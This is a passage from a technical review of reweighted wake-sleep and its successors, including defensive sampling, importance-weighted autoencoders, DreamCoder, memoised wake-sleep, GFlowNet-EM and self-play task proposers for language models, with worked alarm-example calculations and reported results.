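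The gains over the original algorithm were much larger. With one, two and three layers of 200 hidden units, wake-sleep scored 116.3, 106.9 and 101.3, and reweighted wake-sleep scored 103.1, 93.4 and 90.1. The two algorithms differ in both the number of samples and the training of q, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of real observations. Since the choice of update mattered so little in the other experiment, most of the gain probably came from training the generative model on five weighted guesses instead of one.

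Bornschein and Bengio also improved the inference network. They replaced its layers of independent units, which cannot represent explaining away, with a neural autoregressive distribution estimator (NADE), which sets the units one at a time and lets each depend on those before it. The three scores improved to 95.0, 91.1 and 88.9 with the same kind of generative model. The new network is slower because it cannot sample a whole layer at once.

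Five samples were clearly better than one. Beyond five, models with NADE layers hardly improved, while models with independent units kept improving up to about 25. This fits the alarm calculation, where a few samples are enough if the network's guesses are reasonable.

On a smaller set of object silhouettes, with 4,100 training images, a model with NADE layers in both directions scored 104.3, against a previous best of 107.8. The same kind of model had the best score on five of eight further datasets. But reweighted wake-sleep brought no advantage for a shallow model that other methods could already train well. When Bornschein and Bengio used it to retrain an existing model with a single layer of latent variables, they got practically the same result as the model's inventors (84.18 against 84.13).

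### Wake update or sleep phase?

Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, compared the two updates directly. Their results were mixed, though later papers cite the paper as a reason for dropping the sleep phase. The comparison was fair in one respect, because the sleep phase received K fantasies for every K guesses in the wake update, whereas Bornschein and Bengio's published procedure draws one fantasy per step.

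The clearest test used a mixture of 20 clusters along a line, with centres 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 5 each. The generative model only had to learn how common each cluster was, and in the real data, clusters further to the right were more common. Le and colleagues ran the test from two starting points. When the model started with clusters becoming exponentially rarer towards the right, its fantasies looked nothing like the data, and the sleep phase was the worst of all the methods at learning the model. The wake update was the best, provided that it had many samples. When the model started with all clusters equally common, its fantasies were much closer to the data and the sleep phase did better than the wake update.

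The inference network in this test was large enough to represent the true posteriors, so the advantage of real observations had little to do with limited capacity, which is the usual objection to training on fantasies. The sleep phase failed because the badly initialized model hardly ever produced points from the clusters on the right, so the network got almost no training on them.

With two samples per observation, both updates led to a failure that Le and colleagues call branch-pruning. Under the sleep phase, the generative model ended up assigning no probability to any cluster beyond the tenth. The inference network then learned the correct posterior for this truncated model, so it never proposed the missing clusters, and the generative model never received an example of them. The two networks were then consistent with each other, so training stopped improving. Under the wake update, the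 model kept 15 of the 20 clusters. With 20 samples, the wake update found all the clusters, but the sleep phase still lost some.

The second model was a small grammar that generates sentences such as "astronomers saw stars with telescopes". Its latent variable is the parse tree, the series of grammatical choices that produced the sentence. Here the sleep phase was clearly better for both the generative model and the inference network. The wake update improved only slightly as K rose from 2 to 20. A guessed tree is rarely useful because it usually produces a sentence other than the observed one.

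To give such guesses partial credit, Le and colleagues set the likelihood to exp(−L²), where L is the number of edits that separate the two sentences. Take two guesses that are otherwise equally probable, one two edits away from the real sentence and the other three. The first gets a weight 148 times as large (e to the fifth power), and thus more than 99% of the credit, although it is a parse of the wrong sentence. A fantasy pairs each sentence with the tree that actually produced it. (The evidence is thinner than the ten planned runs per setting suggest. Some networks generated such long trees that the runs hit a limit of 100 hours, and on average six of the ten were left for each update.)

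The third model, called Attend, Infer, Repeat, estimates how many digits an image contains and then locates and describes each one. Le and colleagues list it as a case where the wake update is preferable. But they compared the wake update only with VIMCO, a method from the rival family discussed below, so this experiment does not show how the sleep phase would have performed.

They attribute the pattern to two biases. The sleep phase trains the inference network on observations generated by the model, which differ from real data. The wake update uses real observations, but its estimates of their causes are inaccurate. Both biases would vanish if the generative model matched the data and the inference network matched the posterior. Until then, the better choice depends on which bias is larger. The wake update is better when the model generates unrealistic observations, and the sleep phase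 is better when the causes of real observations are hard to infer.

This also accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about using both updates. Le and colleagues found that combining them doubled the sampling and brought "only minor improvements". Bornschein and Bengio's gain over the wake update alone was 0.9 on a score of about 92, which is arguably also minor. Their digit model started from scratch and used only five guesses, so both biases were probably present and neither dominated. In the grammar and the badly initialized mixture, one bias did dominate, and adding the worse update could not help much. *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2020) keeps both updates and averages their gradients.

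### When the network trains on its own guesses

Le and colleagues proposed defensive sampling, a simple fix for missing guesses. Most guesses still come from the inference network, but a fraction δ, which they set to 0.2, comes from a uniform distribution over all causes. The weights use the probabilities of this mixture. In the alarm example, this raises the chance that a guess is a fault from 1% to 10.8%. The chance that ten guesses contain no fault falls from 90% to 32%, and the average update rises from 38% to 96% of the correct one. On the mixture of clusters, defensive sampling prevented branch-pruning and gave the best results with few samples.

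It works there because 20 clusters are few enough for a uniform guess to hit the right one fairly often. A uniform guess at a parse tree or at thirty binary causes would almost always be wrong. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (McNamara, Loper and Regier, 2024) reports that the wake update could still produce far too narrow answers with 1,000 samples, and that defensive sampling did not fix this in their case studies. This is surprising, because forward KL is supposed to favour answers that are too wide.

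They suspect a "circular pathology", in which the network both proposes the guesses and learns from them. They consider the quantity whose gradient the wake update appears to follow, which is the weighted average of −log q(z | x) over guesses from q itself. Lower values are better, and a very narrow q can score well wherever it is centred because it assigns a very high density to its own guesses. For a simple Gaussian model and 10,000 samples, the exact posterior scored 1.4, while a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0001 scored −4.7.

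The argument suggests, but does not prove, that training goes wrong. As McNamara and colleagues acknowledge, the wake update does not minimize this quantity, because it ignores how a change in q would alter the guesses and weights. This distinction matters in the alarm example, where the average update moves towards the correct 0.154 for two or more samples and any starting answer strictly between 0 and 1. The danger is greater for continuous causes, where a narrow q may never produce a guess near the rest of the posterior.

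Their remedy gets the guesses from sequential Monte Carlo, which does not involve q. This procedure starts with samples from the prior and introduces the observation gradually, by raising the likelihood to a power that grows from 0 to 1. At each stage it copies the promising samples, drops the poor ones and moves those that remain slightly. For a ringing alarm, the target probability of a fault would rise from 0.01 at the start to 0.04 when the power is one half and 0.154 at the end. The inference network then learns from the final samples. In experiments on simulated and real data, McNamara and colleagues obtained more accurate posteriors this way than with existing methods, including reweighted wake-sleep.

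This accuracy requires more computation. The procedure needs several stages for each real observation, which is the kind of separate calculation that amortized inference is meant to avoid. The extra computation may still be worthwhile, since it happens only during training and one can save the samples and reuse them. But saved samples are specific to one generative model and become outdated if that model changes.

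Other methods weaken the circularity with less computation. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) draws its guesses from the prior and weights them by their likelihood, so the guesses neither worsen nor improve during training. In the alarm example, the prior probability of a fault is 0.01, so about 90% of batches of ten guesses would contain no fault. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) raises the weights to an adjustable power before normalizing them. A power below 1 keeps a single heavily weighted guess from dominating the update, but adds bias.

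### The rival: importance-weighted autoencoders

Wake-sleep methods have separate objectives for the two networks. The importance-weighted autoencoder, which Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov introduced soon after reweighted wake-sleep, uses the same weights in a single objective for both:

L_K = E[log((1/K) Σ w_k)], averaged over K guesses from q

For K = 1 this is the evidence lower bound. For any K, it never exceeds log p(x), and approaches log p(x) as K grows. For a ringing alarm and an answer of 0.5, the bound is −3.17 with one guess and −3.00 with two, and log p(x) is −2.84.

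A tighter bound helps the generative model but eventually hurts the inference network. In the example, replacing the answer 0.5 with the exact posterior would raise the bound by 0.33 with one guess and by 0.16 with two. With thousands of guesses it would make almost no difference, because the average weight is close to p(x) whatever the network proposes. The gradient that should improve q therefore shrinks faster than its noise, and Finke and Thiéry explain that the signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to 1/√K. The wake update doesn't have this problem, because extra guesses make its estimate of the forward KL gradient more accurate.

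Le and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On the images with several digits, VIMCO, a version of the autoencoder's training for discrete variables, improved up to K = 10 and then got worse, while the wake update kept improving. In another test with up to 5,000 samples on layered networks of binary units, the two methods learned almost equally good generative models when K was large, but the wake update produced much more accurate inference networks.

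The difference is larger when the causes are discrete. Improving q in an autoencoder requires computing how a small change in the network's parameters would alter its guesses. This is easy for a Gaussian cause, because the guess can be written as a mean plus a standard deviation times random noise, and then differentiated. A fault is either present or absent, so a guess about it can't be differentiated in this way. REINFORCE works for discrete guesses but is very noisy, because it trains every choice with one overall score. VIMCO reduces the noise by comparing each guess with the others.

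Another approach replaces each yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8. This breaks down when the choice determines what the model does next. For example, a model that draws a second digit only if there is one would have to draw it anyway and count it as 80% present. With many such choices, the number of branches grows exponentially, and a grammar can have infinitely many. Wake-sleep methods avoid this problem because they treat the sampled causes as fixed targets. They only need to differentiate log q(z | x), which is possible whether z is continuous or discrete.

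Reweighted wake-sleep has a smaller advantage when the causes are continuous, because two modified versions of the autoencoder's gradient remove the noisy terms and keep working as K grows. Finke and Thiéry show that one of them estimates the forward KL gradient, which is the target of reweighted wake-sleep, and that the other minimizes the variance of the importance weights. They conclude that training q directly to produce good guesses is better than training it through the bound.

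Tucker and colleagues found an example where reweighted wake-sleep broke down, and they blamed the lack of a joint objective for the two networks. But one of the modified gradients performed well in the same example, and Finke and Thiéry show that it has no joint objective either. The breakdown must have had another cause, perhaps the errors in the estimated gradient. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) still uses the autoencoder's objective, with a modified gradient that reduces the noise problem.

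### Models with many latent variables

In large models, the number of samples needed becomes the main obstacle. *Massively Parallel Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Heap, Leech and Aitchison, 2023) starts from Chatterjee and Diaconis's result that accurate importance weighting needs a number of samples that grows like the exponential of KL(p || q). If a model has n similar and independent latent variables, the KL is n times as large as for one. For one machine with a ringing alarm and a network that answers 0.5, the KL is 0.264. For thirty such machines the exponential is about 2,700, and for a hundred it is nearly 300 billion.

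Their solution draws K guesses for each latent variable separately and considers every combination. Ten guesses for each of thirty machines make 300 draws but 10^30 combinations. Because the machines are independent, the total weight of all these combinations is still easy to compute, as the product of thirty sums with ten terms each. Realistic models have dependencies, but if each variable depends on only a few others, a similar rearrangement avoids listing the combinations.

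Heap and colleagues tested this on film ratings, with up to 300 users, and on delays of New York school buses. At every K, the new method predicted held-out data better than ordinary reweighted wake-sleep. The new method's steps take longer, so they also compared the two methods by computing time on the film ratings. The advantage there was smaller but still considerable.

The saving depends on the model's structure. If a neural network produces each pixel from all the latent variables, as in most image models, the sum does not split into small parts. The experiments also used a separate q for each dataset and fitted its parameters directly, so they show how to get better weights but do not test a network that answers many different queries.

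A successor, *Massively Parallel Expectation Maximization For Approximate Posteriors* (Heap, Bowyer and Aitchison, 2025), removes the gradient steps. It uses the weighted combinations to estimate the mean and variance of each latent variable, then sets q to a distribution with those values. In the alarm example, a network that output 0.5 and drew one guess of each kind would move straight to 0.154 instead of taking a small step towards it. To limit the effect of unlucky draws, the method averages each new estimate with earlier ones. On models of five datasets, it converged faster than massively parallel reweighted wake-sleep and gave estimates of similar quality. However, it needs a q whose parameters follow directly from the weighted averages, such as a Gaussian, so it does not carry over directly to a neural network that takes x as input.

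### Reweighted wake-sleep in a language model

The latent variables can also be part of a language model's text. Bouayad (2026), in *Weave of Formal Thought*, applies reweighted wake-sleep to StarCoder2-3B, a language model for program code. A parser adds tags that mark grammatical units, such as the beginning of a statement, and the latent variable is the choice of which tags to keep. The same language model serves as both the generative model and the inference network. A small extra output layer gives the probability of keeping each tag. Removing a tag shifts all the text after it, so this is another case where an in-between value would make no sense.

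For each real program, the method draws four selections of tags, weights them and applies the wake update, with no sleep phase. Across ten programming languages, the average prediction loss on the code was 11.6% lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the text alone. For Python, the loss was 0.66, compared with 0.77 after fine-tuning on the text alone and about 0.82 for a model that had to produce every tag. The benefit therefore came from choosing tags selectively. These are training losses on new examples, and Bouayad leaves tests of whether the generated programs run correctly to future work.

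Bouayad gives two reasons for omitting the sleep phase. The first is the usual one, that an untrained generative model produces misleading fantasies, but Bouayad concedes that this applies less here because the language model has already learned to write code. The second is that real code is plentiful, so generating unlimited examples adds little. Neither reason concerns the quality of the answers. The normalized weights are still biased with four guesses per program, and Bouayad suggests that a future version could bring back the sleep phase to move the network closer to the posterior and make the weights more reliable.

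## The case for mixing invented and real problems: program learning and discrete structures

Bouayad could leave out the sleep phase partly because real program code is plentiful, but many other problems have few real examples. DreamCoder, a system that solves problems by writing short programs, typically has only 100 to 200 tasks to learn from. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) considered this too few for a large neural network, so they trained theirs on both real tasks and fantasies. The real tasks keep the practice relevant because they are the ones the network has to solve, while the unlimited supply of fantasies adds breadth.

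In principle, mixing is harmless because it changes how often each query occurs but not its correct answer. Suppose that half the training queries are real observations, half are fantasies, and every answer is a sample from the posterior. Training then minimizes the average forward KL, with each observation x weighted by ½ p_data(x) + ½ p(x), where p_data is the distribution of real observations. Only a network with limited capacity has to trade accuracy on some queries for accuracy on others. The network that had to give the same answer whether or not the alarm rings learned 0.01 from fantasies and 0.077 when half its queries involved a ringing alarm. It would learn 0.044 from an even mix of those two sets of queries.

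Finding answers for the real observations is the hard part. DreamCoder finds them by search, memoised wake-sleep stores the best ones found so far, and GFlowNet-EM trains a network to build them piece by piece.

### How DreamCoder learns

A DreamCoder task usually consists of a few examples of what a program should do, such as turning the list [1 2 3] into [2 4 6]. The program is the latent variable. A library of functions supplies the prior, which favours programs that are short when written with those functions. The likelihood is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 otherwise.

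The system repeats three steps:

1. It tries to solve real tasks. The recognition network reads a task's examples and assigns a probability to every possible program. The system then tries programs in decreasing order of probability until time runs out, and keeps up to five of the best solutions per task.
2. It compresses the solutions. It looks for code that several solutions share and adds it to the library as a new function if this reduces the total description length, which is the length of the library plus the lengths of all the solutions written with it.
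3. It trains the recognition network on an even mix of replays and fantasies. A replay is a real task with a solution from step 1. To make a fantasy, the system samples a random program from the library and runs it on inputs borrowed from real tasks.

For example, a random program might double every number in a list and then reverse the list. It turns [1 2 3] into [6 4 2], and this pair of lists becomes an example in a new task.

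Compression is hard because similar solutions can look different. The programs for "double each number" and "subtract one from each number" share little useful code when written with basic functions. But each can be rewritten in about 10^14 ways, and some of the rewritten versions contain the same general function, map, which applies an operation to every element of a list. DreamCoder represents all these versions in one compact graph, which takes minutes to compute, and picks out the shared function.

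Ellis and colleagues call both the second and third steps sleep, but only the third resembles the original sleep phase. The second, compression, updates the generative model, as the original wake phase did.

The network speeds up the search by narrowing the choice of functions at each step, and the library does so by shortening the programs. The number of programs to try is roughly the number of plausible functions at each step raised to the power of the program's length. A five-step program with ten plausible functions at each step has 100,000 candidates. If the network narrows the ten functions to three, 243 remain. With its learned library, DreamCoder could sort a list using five function calls. The same program needs 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it there by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

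The network and the library also improve each other's training material. A better network solves more real tasks, which gives the compression step more solutions to compress, and a better library produces more interesting fantasies. In a drawing domain, most of the first fantasies were simple line segments, which Ellis and colleagues concede have limited value for training. After 20 cycles, the fantasies combined learned routines into complex figures that did not occur in the real tasks. Replays cannot fully make up for the weak start, because an untrained system solves few tasks and so has little to replay.

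### Training on the best program

The original sleep phase would train the network to recover the program that generated each fantasy. DreamCoder discards that program and treats the fantasy as a new problem. It enumerates programs in decreasing order of probability and trains the network to predict the most probable one that solves the problem.

Many different programs do the same thing. For example, the number 2 can be written as 1 + 1, 1 + (1 + 0) or (0 + 1) + 1. A network trained on sampled programs learns to spread its probability over all these versions, so the search wastes time on duplicates. Training on the best program instead teaches the network a single standard version.

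In the later version of *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested this on simple sums and also varied what the network predicts. A "unigram" network gives each function one probability for the whole program, while a "bigram" network lets that probability depend on which function will receive the result and in which position. The table shows programs sampled from each network after training.

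| Training target | Network | Sums grouped to the right | Additions of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled program | Unigram | 63.0% | 37.4% |
| Sampled program | Bigram | 55.8% | 31.9% |
| Best program | Unigram | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Best program | Bigram | 97.9% | 2.5% |

Only the bigram network trained on the best programs learned both conventions. Grouping to the right is arbitrary, and in other runs the network learned to group to the left. The unigram network avoided adding zero only by never using zero, which is a mistake when the right answer is 0.

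A network trained on this target no longer learns the posterior. "No fault" is always the more probable explanation of a ringing alarm, so the network would put the probability of a fault at 0 instead of 0.154. DreamCoder can tolerate this because it checks every proposed program against the examples, so a bad proposal only wastes search time. It would be a serious defect in a network whose probabilities people rely on directly.

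### Solve rates and ablations

Ellis and colleagues applied the system to eight domains. The table lists those with the most informative figures.

| Domain | Tasks | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 128 for training, 108 for testing | 3.7% before learning, 79.6% after |
| Drawing with a simulated pen | 160, half for testing | Nearly 100% |
| Building block towers | 107, half for testing | Nearly 100% |
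| Physical laws and identities | 60 | 93.3% in the best of five runs, 84.3% on average |
| Basic list programs | 20 | 100% |

The text-editing problems came from a 2017 programming competition, and DreamCoder had ten minutes for each. Under the competition's looser limits, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best competitor. The physics and basic list figures are for tasks the system practised on, so they measure discovery more than generalization.

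Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder with either the library learning or the recognition network removed. On drawings and towers, neither reduced version solved more than 60% of the test tasks. The network also helped DreamCoder build deeper libraries, in which new functions use earlier ones, and deeper libraries correlated with more solved tasks (a correlation of 0.79). In an experiment on text patterns, the full system was given five phone numbers and inferred three digits in brackets, three more digits, a hyphen and four digits. Without the network, it inferred a much looser pattern, which also generated "z40192) 51(8".

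However, removing the recognition network removes both replays and fantasies, so this ablation doesn't test the claim by Ellis and colleagues that fantasies are "critical for data efficiency". The claim is plausible with so few real tasks. One of their comparison systems trained a network only on programs sampled from the initial library, and it too stayed at or below 60% on drawings and towers. But that system also couldn't extend its library, so its failure may have had little to do with the lack of replays. For the 20 basic list programs, Ellis and colleagues left out the network because they thought it would be of little use with so few problems. The next two methods provide more direct tests.

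### Memoised wake-sleep: storing the best answers

Reweighted wake-sleep discards even its best guesses after one training step. This is especially wasteful for programs, because each observation may have only a handful of good explanations, and each takes a long search to find. Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*, proposed keeping the best guesses.

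For each real observation x, the algorithm stores a memory of M different programs. Each time it returns to x, it does the following:

1. It draws R new programs from the recognition network.
2. It compares them with those in the memory and keeps the M programs with the highest p(x, z).
3. It samples one program from the memory, with probability proportional to p(x, z), and trains the generative model on it.
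4. It trains the recognition network, either on the same program and observation (a replay) or on a fresh fantasy.

The memory acts as a small approximate posterior. If the stored programs cover a share C of the true posterior probability, the reverse KL from the memory to the posterior is exactly −log C. With a fixed generative model, replacing a stored program with a more probable one always improves the approximation because it increases C. If the memory can store only one explanation for a ringing alarm, it ends up holding "no fault", which covers 0.846 of the posterior and leaves a divergence of 0.167. If it can store two, it holds both explanations in the correct proportions and the divergence is zero. A network that gives a fault a probability of 0.01 has a 63% chance of sampling one within 100 tries, and the memory then keeps it.

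The recognition network's task is therefore easier than in the original algorithm, because it has to propose a good program only once, whereas the earlier methods need good proposals every time. The memory also works better than the saved samples from sequential Monte Carlo when the generative model changes, because the algorithm rescores the stored programs with the current model at each visit. This keeps their weights up to date, though the memory may not contain the best program under the new model.

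The method depends on the posterior being concentrated on a few causes. In a clustering problem with tightly grouped points, storing one program and drawing one new guess gave a divergence 10.26 lower than the better of two methods without a memory. When the clusters overlapped heavily and many groupings were plausible, the advantage shrank to 0.07. The causes must also be discrete. *Hybrid Memoised Wake-Sleep* (2021) explains that continuous guesses are all different, so the memory would fill with minor variations of the best value.

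Hewitt and colleagues tested replays and fantasies as alternatives in two domains. In the first, the system received five strings of the same kind, such as dates or product codes, and had to infer a pattern that generates them. In the second, it received images, each drawn column by column by a simple rule, with 2% of the pixels flipped at random. It had to infer the rule for each image and the overall noise level. A system that infers the wrong rules attributes the mismatch to noise, so the error in its noise estimate indicates how well inference works. The table shows results for K = 2 and K = 10, where K is the number of programs the algorithm evaluates per step, and lower scores are better.

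| Method | Recognition network learns from | Text patterns, K = 2 | Text patterns, K = 10 | Hard images, K = 2 | Hard images, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted wake-sleep | Real data | 87.1 | 85.0 | 10.27 | 2.43 |
| Reweighted wake-sleep | Fantasies | 88.9 | 85.5 | 23.07 | 15.53 |
| Memoised wake-sleep | Replays | 84.1 | 82.5 | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| Memoised wake-sleep | Fantasies | 82.5 | 82.8 | 5.98 | 4.24 |

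The memory improved results in every column, whichever source the network learned from. On text patterns, training on fantasies worked slightly better than training on replays when K was 2, and slightly worse when K was 10. With K = 2 the memory holds only one program per observation, so replays offer little variety, and fantasies may have made up for that.

On the hard images, where there are about four billion possible rules, training on fantasies was several times worse than training on replays. In an easier version of the task with only 256 rules, both kinds of memoised training had almost no error. One possible reason is that a model with wrong rules overestimates the noise, so its fantasies are noisier than the real images and the network learns less from them about the real images, whereas replays use the real images from the start.

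Fantasies still have a theoretical advantage when the generative model is fixed. According to the supplement to *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*, a sufficiently flexible network trained on fantasies then converges to the true posterior, while one trained on replays can learn only the best approximation with M programs. But when the generative model is also learning, training with replays is guaranteed to reach a local optimum of the evidence lower bound, provided that the network always gives good programs some probability. Neither the original wake-sleep algorithm nor reweighted wake-sleep has this guarantee.

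Hewitt and colleagues used replays by default because they worked well and saved the computation needed to generate fantasies. Fantasies are therefore an optional part of memoised wake-sleep, and these experiments don't show whether training on both would have been better still.

### GFlowNet-EM: building structures piece by piece

A memory holds answers only for observations in the training data. For a new observation, the recognition network has to produce the answer by itself, which is difficult when the answer is a large structure with many interdependent parts. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds such a structure in a series of choices and learns to produce each possible result with probability proportional to a given score. *GFlowNet-EM for Learning Compositional Latent Variable Models* (Hu, Malkin and colleagues, 2023) sets the score to p(x, z). For any fixed x, p(x, z) is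 proportional to the posterior, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior.

Their main application was inferring the parse tree of a sentence. The network starts with the separate words and repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces under a grammatical label until a single tree remains. A sentence of 20 words takes 19 joins and has about 1.8 billion possible tree shapes, ignoring labels. Each choice depends on the pieces built so far, so the network can represent explaining away.

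A common way to train a GFlowNet is the trajectory balance loss. For one path of choices that ends in the structure z, it is:

loss = [log (Z(x) P_F(path) / (p(x, z) P_B(path)))]²

P_F(path) is the probability that the network makes these choices. Different orders of joining can lead to the same tree, so P_B(path) divides each tree's score among the paths that lead to it. Z(x) is a learned estimate of p(x). If the loss is zero for every path, Z(x) P_F(path) = p(x, z) P_B(path). Summing over all paths to z gives Z(x) q(z | x) = p(x, z), since the shares P_B add to 1. The network's distribution q is then the posterior.

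There is only one choice for the alarm, so P_B is 1. The loss is zero for both causes if Z is 0.0585 and q gives a fault the probability 0.154. Suppose instead that q is 0.01 and Z is 0.05. The loss for "no fault" is still zero, because 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. The loss for "fault" is large (8.4), but the network samples a fault only once in 100 tries, so training rarely includes that loss. In a problem with billions of trees, it might never include it. Hu and colleagues call this failure posterior collapse, and they add a sleep phase to prevent it.

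The sleep phase samples a tree and a sentence from the current grammar, takes the tree apart in a random order using P_B, and trains the network to make the same joins in reverse order, given the sentence. This exposes the network to trees it would rarely produce itself. Training on real sentences continues at the same time. Hu and colleagues also have the network try some unlikely choices, and they use a short run of a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampler, which makes random changes to a guess and tends to keep those that improve it.

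The "EM" stands for expectation maximization, a classic method that alternates between inferring the causes of real observations and updating the generative model. In the grammar experiments, the generative model is updated only when the network's average loss is below a threshold. Without this threshold, the grammar tended to collapse and stop using most of its symbols.

Hu and colleagues measured what the sleep phase contributes to grammar learning, using newspaper sentences of up to 20 words. The table shows the negative log-likelihood per word, where lower is better. In the first column, the grammar is fixed, so the scores measure only the network, and a perfect network would score 5.65. In the second column, the system also learns the grammar, and the scores measure how good that grammar is.

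| Training of the network | Fixed grammar | Grammar learned at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet training and sleep phase | 5.97 | 5.70 |
| GFlowNet training without sleep phase | 8.56 | 5.91 |
| Sleep phase only | 6.03 | 6.08 |

With a fixed grammar, adding GFlowNet training to training on fantasies improves the result by only 0.06. This fits the guarantee that McNamara and colleagues proved for a fixed generative model, although their theorem does not cover this kind of network. When the grammar is also learning, neither source is enough by itself, and fantasies alone give a worse result than either GFlowNet training alone or the two combined. This is the clearest evidence for mixing because it compares the two sources separately and together within one system.

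It is less clear why fantasies alone do worse here. Hu and colleagues suggest that the changing grammar is hard to follow without exploration, but the lack of MCMC steps, which improve the guesses for real sentences, may matter more. Removing only these steps from the full system raised the score to 6.02, almost as high as with fantasies alone, while removing only the exploratory choices left it at 5.70.

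The full method also compared well with exact inference. For this type of grammar, an algorithm can sum over all possible trees, and doing so gave a score of 5.61. Learning from trees sampled from the exact posterior gave 5.74, no better than the 5.70 from the network's approximate samples. Exact methods become impractical if a grammatical rule can also depend on the rule above it, because the computation then grows with the fifth power of sentence length. GFlowNet-EM could still train such a grammar, and the score improved to 5.46 or better.

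Hu and colleagues also tested GFlowNet-EM on images of handwritten digits, using a 4 × 4 grid of symbols as the latent variable that summarized each digit. They compared it with a VQ-VAE, a standard model whose encoder gives a single best grid for each image. With four, eight and ten possible symbols, GFlowNet-EM scored 74.2, 70.7 and 70.7, while the VQ-VAE scored 86.4, 80.8 and 83.0 (lower is better). GFlowNet-EM took about three hours to train, and the VQ-VAE took 15 minutes. All the GFlowNet versions used a sleep phase, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fantasies contributed to the gain. In the basic version, the fantasies were generated from uniformly random grids and did not look like real digits, but they may still have helped the network explore grids it would not otherwise have proposed.

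### Dreams in language models

Recent systems use different parts of this design. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies DreamCoder's search and compression to descriptions of events. *Dr. Boot* (2025) compares DreamCoder with language models that write their own programming puzzles and train on solutions checked by an interpreter.

*Discovery by Dreaming* (2026) comes closer to mixing replays and fantasies. Its system, DREAMS, trains a language model on different kinds of conversation in sequence, such as coding and then general knowledge, and adds synthetic examples based on earlier material. Some are replays, which paraphrase earlier conversations. Others are "counterfactuals", in which the model writes a different but plausible response, or "edge cases", which are deliberately ambiguous or difficult.

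Unlike wake-sleep fantasies, these invented examples are not guaranteed to have correct answers. A language model that writes a new response to an existing prompt starts with the question, so its answer is only as good as its current ability. For programs, an interpreter can provide some of this guarantee, but most conversations have no such check.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a model that first consolidates what it has recently learned and then "dreams" by generating its own training data. Dreams drawn only from what the model already knows may contain little that is new, so during dreaming the model also activates a randomly chosen one of its many specialized subnetworks, which mixes in unrelated knowledge. It then keeps only the dreams that seem most likely to improve its performance. The paper reports that consolidation and dreaming together make the model less prone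 to forgetting earlier material, but this result does not separate their effects.

Selecting which dreams to train on can also change what the network learns. In the alarm example, if every dream with a silent alarm were discarded, the network would still learn a fault probability of 0.154 for a ringing alarm, because the selection depends only on the question. But if half of the false alarms were discarded, 9 faults would remain for every 24.75 false alarms, and the network would learn 0.267. A filter that depends on both the question and the answer is therefore safe only if it favours correct answers. DreamCoder's replays meet this condition because the system stores a program only if it reproduces the examples. A filter based on expected improvement meets it only to the extent that its measure of improvement favours correct answers.

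## The case for rewarding hard questions: language models that set their own tasks

A wake-sleep fantasy comes with its answer, while a language model that writes its own tasks must get the answers from a program, a proof checker, a document, or a vote among its own attempts. But the model has some control over what it practises. Wake-sleep training samples fantasies in proportion to their probability under the generative model, however well the inference network already handles them. A task writer can instead aim for questions that the learner only sometimes gets right.

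In these systems, a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. One language model often plays both roles. Both improve through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds.

### Turning difficulty into a reward

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the proposer as follows:

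r = 1 − s if s lies between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that peaks in the middle:

r = 1 − 2|s − ½|

R-Zero has no outside source of answers, so its s is the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), whose proposer writes questions about documents, also gives the highest reward when s = 1/2. Its reward is exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02), where v = s(1 − s) is the variance of the solver's results.

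| Attempts solved | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

(In R-Zero, 0% cannot occur, because at least one attempt always matches the most common answer.)

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but their formula gives 0.875 to a task solved once in eight attempts and only 0.5 to one solved four times. However, the solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard task, which then earns nothing. If the solver's true success rate is p, the average reward over eight attempts is therefore (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

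The argument for tasks of medium difficulty starts from how the solver learns. R-Zero and many similar systems compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that did better than average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the solver learns nothing from the comparison. Huang and colleagues also show that the KL divergence between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the solver's success rate. This quantity is largest when s is 50%. However, it gives only a lower bound, which is zero for a task the solver never solves, even though the solver may be very far from the best one.

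### Answers from running code: Absolute Zero

In Absolute Zero, a task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The solver sees two of these and has to work out the third, either by predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Training starts from a single program that returns its input. The proposer then sees six earlier tasks in its prompt and has to write a different one. Python runs each new program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs. The labels are almost perfectly accurate throughout training because they come from running the programs.

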